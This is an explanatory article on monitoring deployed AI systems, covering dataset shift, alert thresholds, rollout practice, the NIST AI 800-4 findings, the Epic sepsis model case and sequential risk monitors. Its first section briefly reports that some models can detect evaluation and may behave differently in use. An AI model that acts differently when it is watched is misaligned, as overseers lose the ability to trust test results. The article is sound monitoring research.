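# Continuous testing and monitoring of AI systems after deployment

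## What can go wrong after release, and what ongoing testing has to catch

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after people have started to use it in earnest. Continuous testing goes further by repeating tests on the deployed system, on a schedule or whenever something changes, and acting on the results. Software engineers did both long before machine learning, mostly by watching for crashes, slow responses and error messages. AI systems need more than that, because a model can return a well-formed answer at the usual speed and still be wrong, with nothing unusual in the log. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe such failures as silent in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*.

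A test before release covers one version of the model, with one set of working components, in one operating environment. The operating environment is everything outside the model that affects its inputs or the correctness of its outputs, including users, sensors, data sources, place and season. If the testers chose their cases well, the score is good evidence of how the system performs under those conditions. It is evidence of next year's performance only to the extent that nothing relevant has changed, and the score can't show whether anything has. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies two further weaknesses that matter most for generative AI. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so running a test once shows only one of many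 possible results. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

### Three sources of later failure

A system's environment can change even if the system itself stays the same. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients a hospital's sepsis alarm had to assess. Monitoring therefore has to include recording the model's inputs and comparing them with the data the developers used to build and test it.

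Parts of the system can also break. A fault is a defect or a broken component, and a failure is the wrong service that users then receive. A long time can pass between the two. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that his or her team had joined some tables and applied some filters, and noticed only after a few months that one filter was excluding a quarter of the data. Data problems are common. Corrupted, stale or missing data was the main problem in six of the seven focus groups the researchers held, which involved 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Systems therefore need fault tolerance, the ability to keep giving acceptable service, or to stop safely, when a fault is present. This usually means a fallback, which is simpler or safer behaviour that the system switches to when its normal operation can no longer be trusted. Alerting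 an engineer cannot replace a fallback when harm occurs within seconds.

The model itself can also change after release. A locked model keeps the same parameters between releases. Under continuous learning, the developer changes the parameters using data gathered in use, either automatically or in frequent releases. In both cases, the model in service eventually differs from the one that passed the test, and a better model does not guarantee a better system. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools). The teams had fitted their prompts, surrounding code and evaluations to the behavior of one particular model. A newer model could break the workflow, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones. This requires control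 over learning and updating: rules on what may alter the model, a regression test before each change takes effect (to check whether the update has damaged something that worked before), and a way to restore the previous version.

A broken data feed and a change in customer behaviour can both cause an odd shift in a model's predictions, so the shift alone may not reveal the cause. One team in the focus groups investigated by checking each customer segment separately. False positives had risen in some segments and false negatives in others, and every segment was affected. A holiday or a sales campaign would normally affect only some segments, so the pattern suggested an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in an upstream service.

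### Two ways for data to change, and why one is invisible

Dataset shift is a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a system and the data it now meets. Write x for an input and y for the correct answer. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of meeting each pair, splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(x) describes which inputs turn up and how often. P(y|x) describes which answer is correct, given the input. Either factor can move.

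Suppose an app that names trees from photographs is right on 95% of pictures with leaves and 60% of pictures of bare branches (the figures are invented). In summer, 90% of the pictures show leaves, and overall accuracy is 91.5%. In winter only 30% do, and accuracy falls to 70.5%. The mix of pictures has changed, but the correct name for any given picture has not, and the app is as accurate on each kind as before. This is usually called covariate shift. It can also raise accuracy, as it would here if the share of pictures with leaves grew.

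Suppose a route planner estimates driving time from the route, the hour and the weather, and the city then lowers its speed limit. Drivers make the same trips at the same hours in the same weather, but each trip now takes longer. The distribution of inputs, P(x), is unchanged, but the distribution of driving times for given inputs, P(y|x), has changed. This is called concept drift.

No monitor can detect pure concept drift from inputs and outputs alone. The distribution of inputs stays the same, and because the model computes its outputs from the inputs, the distribution of outputs does too. Any statistic computed from them will therefore also stay the same, apart from chance variation. Finding the error requires ground-truth labels, which are the correct answers against which outputs are scored.

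Label shift is a mixed case that matters in medicine. The joint distribution also factors as P(y)P(x|y), and in label shift P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, more people have influenza in January, but their symptoms are the same as at other times of year. This generally changes the inputs, because more people cough, and also what a cough means, because it now more often indicates influenza. A monitor on the inputs can detect the extra coughing but cannot determine whether the cause is more influenza or a new disease with the same symptoms.

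Monitoring tools mostly measure what is easy to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, product pages and other sources. The most commonly monitored properties included shifts in inputs and in predictions. Concept drift was the least common, appearing in only two sources.

How long a label takes to arrive depends on the task. The route planner gets one at the end of each trip. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer reads a statement and disputes it. A loan can take years to default, and the bank never gets a label for an applicant it refused.

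Worse, a system that works can make its own labels misleading. If a model flags patients likely to return to hospital, and staff respond so well that none of them comes back, every flag looks like a false alarm. Leest and colleagues found that some teams deal with this by having the model make predictions for a small group, not acting on them, and observing what happens. Two of the seven focus groups described doing so. In two others, regulation or the consequences of a missed case ruled it out. Teams more commonly use a proxy, a signal that is available sooner and tends to move with the true answer. In their review, Naveed and colleagues list how far to trust the proxy as an open question.

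### From baseline to retest

Ongoing testing runs as a loop. The team records a baseline of how the system behaves when it is healthy, then picks a signal to measure in service and a threshold beyond which the signal counts as abnormal. When the signal crosses the threshold, an alarm goes off, and someone diagnoses the cause and acts. The team then tests again, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

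A simple signal is the share of cases that a model marks positive. One team in the focus groups knew that this share should stay steady, for example at around 5%, and treated a jump to 20% as proof that something was wrong with either the population or the model. Setting a threshold for smaller changes is harder. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the daily share falls outside 4% to 6%. With 1,000 independent cases a day and a true rate of 5%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the alarm will sound on roughly one day in eight even when nothing is wrong. With 10,000 cases a day, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points and there are almost no false alarms. The same threshold would therefore work for a large bank but be useless for a small clinic. If a team monitors many such signals with thresholds that are slightly too tight, its staff will soon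 ignore all the alarms.

One team in the focus groups treated a shift as real only when more than one signal changed at the same time, for example when the proportion of empty values in an input rose as the predictions changed. This reduces false alarms but misses any problem that affects only one signal.

Diagnosing a problem takes most of the time. Only two of the seven focus groups had maps showing how data flowed from source tables to the model. Another team spent what a member called "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the intake of source data. The system had recorded the version change, but nobody had connected that record to the alarm.

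### Changing a model without exposing everyone

Where the cause or the cure is a new version, engineers have three standard ways of limiting the damage.

In shadow running, the new version runs beside the old one on the same live inputs. Users see only the old version's answers, and the team compares these with the new version's. This exposes crashes, slowness and unexpected disagreements at no risk to users. It does not show how people would react to the new answers, and a disagreement alone does not show which version is right.

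A staged release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share only if measurements stay acceptable. This shows how real users react to the new version. A first stage of 1,000 requests will catch gross errors but usually miss rare ones, however serious. Even if none of those requests fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

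Rolling back a deployed system to an earlier version is the quickest fix for a bad update, provided that the earlier version still exists and still runs. Teams don't always control this. Of the 20 agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 used closed models from outside suppliers, and a team can't roll back to a model its supplier has retired. Rollback also doesn't help when the environment has changed, because the old version is at least as out of date as the new one.

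### What NIST found missing

NIST's report AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) is the fullest official account of these difficulties. To prepare it, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts the material into six categories of monitoring.

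| Category | What it asks | One difficulty on record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too little ground-truth data |
| Operational | Is service steady across the infrastructure? | Logs scattered over separate systems |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and system affect each other |
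| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | No settled measures of benefit |

These gaps affect nearly every step of the loop. Practitioners had no agreed methods. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee remarked. They also lacked established baselines, thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review, and ground-truth data for checking suspected problems. For generative systems, the lack of ground truth is more than a delay, because without a reference answer an evaluator often can't reliably tell whether an output was correct. The logs needed for diagnosis were scattered across distributed systems or held by another company. A developer may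 not know how customers use its model unless the business that deployed it reports back.

European Union law requires monitoring of high-risk AI, but AI 800-4 sets no requirements. It records challenges and expert opinion, and its workshop quotations come from notes and are not attributed by name. It is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but weak evidence of how common each difficulty is.

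### What teams do in practice

Evidence of how often these problems occur has to come from surveys. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy percent had encountered problems in live systems, most often with the accuracy or correctness of the model's outputs. Respondents preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked by hand because the tools were complicated or did not suit their field. They also complained of alert fatigue and thresholds that were hard to set. The sample leaned towards small teams, and the researchers recruited it largely through direct messages on LinkedIn, so the 70% is not an industry rate. The figure may even be too low, because teams that don't monitor their models will report few problems, and an earlier survey of 188 practitioners,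 cited by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in production had no monitoring at all.

Evaluation of agents relies even more on people. Pan and colleagues analysed survey responses on 86 deployed systems alongside their interviews, and found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Three-quarters of the teams used expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, instead of formal benchmarks. Their data end in November 2025, and agents are changing quickly, so they present the figures as a description of how teams work, not as fixed rates. A participant in a study by Leest and colleagues described a similar reliance on people: "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." But a team without a benchmark has no fixed set of cases to rerun when its supplier changes the model.

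The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues shows a similar division of labour across the wider field. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people configure the monitors and investigate the alerts. Finding the root cause was the most frequently reported challenge, in 31 sources, just ahead of unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30. The review divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent software on top of it, the computing infrastructure, and the application where people use the result. No source monitored all five, and only eight monitored four. Separate tools can easily miss a fault that begins in one layer and appears in another.

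There is little evidence that the monitors themselves work. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live production. This is partly because 39 of the reviewers' 94 sources were tool websites, which aren't expected to report controlled trials. But a team without its own monitoring engineers is likely to buy one of these products, and for most of them the only public evidence is the vendor's own claims.

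## A hospital sepsis alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic

Until 2021, hospitals that ran the Epic Sepsis Model also had to rely mostly on the vendor's own figures. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment lowers the risk of death. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical-record software from Epic Systems, which built the model to identify patients with sepsis that staff might otherwise recognize late. Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

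Every 15 minutes, the model computes a score from data already in the patient's electronic record, including orders for antibiotics. A score at or above a threshold, which each hospital chooses, triggers an alert. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The first version was a locked model, a logistic regression with fixed weights, so the same record always produced the same score. If the alerts changed while the threshold stayed the same, the patients or the data about them must have changed.

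### What the Michigan team measured

For the first independent validation, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The counts in *External Validation* are enough to fill in the whole table:

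| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its specificity, the share of cases without sepsis that triggered no alert, was 83%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

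Unlike those three figures, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. MedCity News (2021) incorrectly took this to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly. At a threshold of 6, the model was right in about 80% of hospitalizations, while an alarm that never went off would have been right in 93%.

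An alert is useful only if staff haven't already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases. The researchers considered this a poor result. Epic's spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, cited the same 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. During the study, the model flagged about four such patients a week, while about 135 hospitalizations a week had a false alert. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each assessment takes and what else the nurse would have been doing.

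Epic also objected that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, however, because AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds.

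The dispute over the definition of sepsis matters more. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. When Epic released a second version in 2022, its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition", and that the new version used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition.

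Epic is right that the choice of sepsis definition changes the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Sepsis-3 yielded 5,832 cases, and the definition used for US hospital quality reporting yielded 2,366. The AUC of the second version of Epic's model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

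Even so, Epic's original way of dating the onset is a poor fit for an early-warning system, because the model gets credit for agreeing with a doctor who is already acting. A later Michigan study tested for this and found that the first version could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers left out scores from after the start of treatment, according to Dutta and colleagues. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode the clinician's suspicion, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. An antibiotic order is a likely example. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues,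 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked this complaint by counting alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

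| Week, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Between the three weeks before the first case and the three weeks after it, the number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day more than doubled.

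The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. Their absence could have raised the share to 14% at most. That figure assumes that none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, which leaves the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients. At least 410 alerts a day therefore came from patients who were sicker than the usual ones, or whose records resembled those of sicker patients.

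The table also shows why a team should monitor a share instead of a count. In the nine weeks up to and including the first case, the share stayed between 9% and 10%. A week later it was 11%, but the number of alerts, 911, was still within its earlier range because there were fewer patients. The following week the share reached 15%, so an automatic check with a limit of, say, 12% would have gone off roughly a week before Michigan's pause. But that limit is chosen in hindsight, and the figures pool 24 hospitals. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, while smaller ones varied more, so a limit this tight could have caused false alarms at some of them.

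### Why the alert rate does not give the accuracy

Perhaps there was simply more sepsis. To see how much that could explain, write π for the share of patients with sepsis, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The share of patients with an alert is then

$$a = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

With the Michigan values of 33% and 83%, and sepsis in 7% of patients, a is about 18%. If the share with sepsis doubles to 14%, a rises only to about 19%. The increase is small because the alarm goes off for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Even if every patient had sepsis, a would be 33%, which is less than double the original 18%.

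Under pure label shift, in which sepsis becomes more common but looks the same as before, sensitivity and specificity would stay the same and the alert rate would barely change. A doubling therefore suggests that the mix of patients changed the error rates too. For instance, patients with COVID-19 but no sepsis may have scored higher than the surgical patients they replaced, which would lower specificity. Patients with sepsis may have been sicker and easier to detect, which would raise sensitivity. This is only an illustration, because the validation counted hospitalizations with an alert at any point in the stay, while the 24-hospital study counted patients with an alert on a given day.

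The formula is one equation with three unknowns, so very different alarms can produce the same alert rate a. For example, two hypothetical hospitals each have 1,000 patients and 210 alerts. In the first, 200 patients have sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 140 of them and for 70 others, so two-thirds of its alerts are correct. In the second, 70 patients have sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 23 of them and for 187 others, so only 11% of its alerts are correct. Monitoring alert volume alone would not reveal any difference between the two hospitals.

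Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from their data which of these hospitals Michigan resembled in April 2020. The extra alerts may well have been correct, because more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so a correct alert might still have prompted the wrong response. The case for the pause is that nurses who were already short of time had 43% more alerts to answer, and that clinicians using their own judgement had been catching most sepsis without the model's help.

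Determining whether the alarm is accurate requires ground-truth labels. Statistical tests for harmful shift can work with few labels, but the alarm itself can change the labels for sepsis.

### When treatment changes the label

A correct sepsis alert later counts as false if prompt treatment prevents the sepsis. Good care can likewise make a readmission model's flags look like false alarms. These are feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data that people later use to judge it.

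An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis without the alarm. The alarm flags 60 of them and 140 others, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its true positive predictive value is 30%. Now suppose that prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60. The hospital's data will contain 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged, and the analyst will calculate a sensitivity of 43% and a positive predictive value of 15%, although the model hasn't changed. More effective treatment would lower both figures further.

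Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations in their preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Using a published hospital model and its patient data, they assigned treatment to some flagged patients who had received none, then changed a bad outcome to a good one for a chosen fraction of them. The measured AUC fell steeply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions were as good as before. In a second set of simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 made the measured sensitivity wrong by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value wrong by about 65%. A hospital that relied on such figures might retrain or abandon a working alarm because the treatment it prompted had made it look less accurate.

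The error can also run in the opposite direction, making a sepsis alert look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from records, requires signs of organ damage together with a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are already failing for some other reason, the case now meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this may have inflated their results. They found that the rate of cases meeting the definition did not rise after hospitals switched to the new version. This suggests that the switch did not add to the problem, but every hospital in the study had already used the old version's alerts, so the earlier rate may also have been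 inflated.

Each remedy has drawbacks. A hospital can hide the scores of a random group of patients, much as some of Leest and colleagues' business teams did, and measure accuracy on them alone. This amounts to a permanent randomized trial, and once staff rely on the alarm, the patients without it may get worse care. Tracking patient outcomes instead avoids that problem, but outcomes can improve because of the season or a new treatment, and can fail to improve because staff ignore an accurate alarm. A third option is to add the treatment to the model's inputs. According to Ansari and colleagues, published prediction models rarely meet the assumptions this requires, and it can increase the error because such a model often associates the treatment with higher risk.

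Their own proposal is to estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back. In the example above, 40 unflagged patients developed sepsis, the data contain 70 cases, and the alerts prevented 30. The corrected sensitivity is

$$1 - \frac{40}{70+30} = 60\%$$

which is the true value. The method recovered the true values in their simulations as well. The difficulty is in finding the 30. It requires a sound estimate of how well treatment works, and that estimate assumes that treated and untreated patients do not differ in some way the data fail to capture, which nobody can test. The method also assumes one prediction per patient. Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes, so the correction doesn't yet fit the alarm that most needs it.

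Shadow running removes the feedback loop because nobody acts on the scores. It works best before launch. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### The second version under test

Epic's second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data, as all four health systems in the 2026 validation did before launch. The study covered 227,091 encounters and used, for each health system, the threshold at which the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

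| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites' thresholds differ widely, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many more cases than it expected. Even after local retraining, performance was weakest at the two systems that consisted only of large referral centers. The first version had similarly done worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.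 Performance could therefore plausibly change as a hospital's patients change over time, just as it varies between hospitals.

False alerts remain common. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the alarm both by patient and by prediction, using 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. One reason for the gap is that patients without sepsis typically left within hours, so the alarm had little time to go off by mistake.

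Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and found that an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the total number. In the Tufts data, however, the same silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which then silences the later, correct one. The Tufts study is a preprint and used the version without local retraining, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. A hospital can check by testing the alarm with its silencing rules switched on, as its nurses use it.

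### Checks by the hospitals themselves

Epic now also advises hospitals to check the model locally, and told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that this had been its guidance to customers. But a check at launch covers only that season's patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week from March to August 2024, while the model ran silently, and found no drift. Clinicians did not see the scores, so treatment prompted by alerts could not have distorted the result. This makes the evidence unusually clean, but it covers less than six months and no shock like that of 2020.

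Such checks seem to be rare. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Upgrading has also been slow. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 health care organizations were using the second version for live predictions, and more than 100 were still using the first.

A hospital's monitoring plan can schedule reviews too far apart to catch a sudden change. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with a quarterly review and a new validation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. In spring 2020 the share of patients with alerts doubled in three weeks, so a quarterly review could easily have come too late. The AUC trigger is also flawed because successful treatment can set it off. Tracking the share of patients with alerts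 weekly or daily requires no labels and would have caught the surge sooner, but someone must have the authority to act on the results. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that any health system using such alerts is responsible for being able to assess them quickly and switch them off.

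## A statistical monitor that needs few labels

A hospital can easily count its sepsis alerts, but someone has to review patients' records to find out how many were correct. Most deployed models likewise produce many predictions but have few ground-truth labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones, for which a second model supplies stand-in labels. The monitor limits the chance of a false alarm however long it runs. It is meant to improve on two older kinds of monitor. Tests on inputs need no labels but also react to harmless changes, while error monitors react only to harm but need many labels.

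### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one variable, such as patients' age. For every age z, take the share of earlier patients who were no older than z, and the same share among recent patients. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

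$$Z=\max_z\,\lvert F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\rvert$$

If 40% of earlier patients were 60 or younger and only 25% of recent ones are, the gap at age 60 is 15 points. With 10,000 patients in each group, a gap of about 2 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A busy service will therefore often get significant results from differences too small to matter.

Images and text have far too many variables to test one by one. Kernel tests instead measure the similarity between pairs of cases, and compare the average within each group with the average between the groups. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried many combinations of preprocessing method and statistical test on image data. They got the best results by passing the images through a trained classifier and testing its outputs, which are far fewer than the pixels.

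A significant result shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model has become worse. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, describes a model that predicts income from US census survey data. The inputs from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differed from the Californian inputs by similar amounts, so a test on the inputs would have treated the two moves alike. But the model's error rate fell slightly from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in DC, while in South Dakota it rose to 27.8%, a serious failure.

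Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. They suggest training a second classifier to separate old data from new, having a person label the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the deployed model on those. This takes few labels, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual cases, which may be much lower than accuracy overall.

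### Measuring errors instead

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should depend only on whether a shift is harmful. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digit within the image looks like the least harmful distortion to a person, but it harmed the network most. With photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently did significant damage. In both cases, looking at the inputs would have been a poor way to judge the harm.

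Their monitor tracks loss, a number from 0 to 1 that scores a single prediction, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Risk is the expected loss under given conditions. If R₁ is the risk at the first step after release, R₂ at the second and so on, the running risk is their average so far:

$$\bar R_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}R_s$$

Nobody can observe a risk directly, so the monitor uses bounds. From labelled data collected before release, the team computes U₀, an upper bound on the original risk. From labels collected in use, it computes L_t, a lower bound on the running risk, and updates it at every step. The alarm goes off when

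$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$$

where ε is the increase that the team is willing to tolerate. In one simulation the researchers had 1,000 labelled cases from before release, which left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points, and they set ε to 5 points. The lower bound therefore had to be at least 7.5 points above the error rate measured before release.

### Why ordinary tests fail when a team repeats them

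Suppose a team tests its model every week at a 5% error rate, the model never gets worse, and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%$$

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard bound and a target error rate of 10%. The error rate met the target when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked continuously.

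The obvious correction divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 52 tests. A weekly result then has to be about 3.1 standard errors from normal to raise an alarm, instead of 1.6, so the monitor misses moderate problems. The team also has to know in advance how many tests it will run. For monitoring with no end date, it could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, but by the twentieth test the allowance is about 5 in 100 million. In the simulations of Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds corrected in this way did not become narrower as more data arrived.

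A time-uniform bound solves the problem. It holds at every step at once, with a stated probability δ that it ever fails:

$$P(\text{there is some } t \text{ with } \bar R_t<L_t)\le\delta$$

One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model's error rate is above 10%. Each labelled case multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9 if the model was wrong and by 0.9 if it was right. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. A team can check the balance after every case, for years, and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Playing the same game against every possible error rate gives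 the lower bound, which is the lowest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

The game also shows how detection delay depends on the false-alarm limit. The table gives roughly how many labelled cases it takes to detect an error rate above 10%, if the gambler happens to choose the best stake for the true rate.

| True error rate | At most 5% chance of a false alarm | At most 0.1% chance of a false alarm |
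|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| 15% | 240 | 560 |
| 20% | 70 | 160 |

Making false alarms 50 times less likely multiplies the delay by only about 2.3, but detecting a rise to 12% takes about 20 times as many labels as detecting a rise to 20%. A team that complains of false alarms can therefore tighten its limit on them with a fairly small increase in delay. It should choose the tolerance ε with care, however, because error rates only slightly above it may take a very long time to detect.

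### Changes that come late

Running risk can be slow to reveal a failure in a system that has been in use for a long time. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of cases for a year and then on 15%, and the team tolerates an increase of 5 points. Even if the team has every label, the running risk passes 10% only after another year at the higher rate, because the average still includes the first year's results. Zhang and colleagues use the same average, and say they aim to detect persistent degradation rather than momentary lapses.

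Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises the alarm as soon as any test does. This guarantees an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, but no longer guarantees a low probability of ever having one. With daily steps, a δ of 5% gives a minimum average of only 20 days. A δ of 0.1% raises it to 1,000 days, with roughly the extra delay shown in the table.

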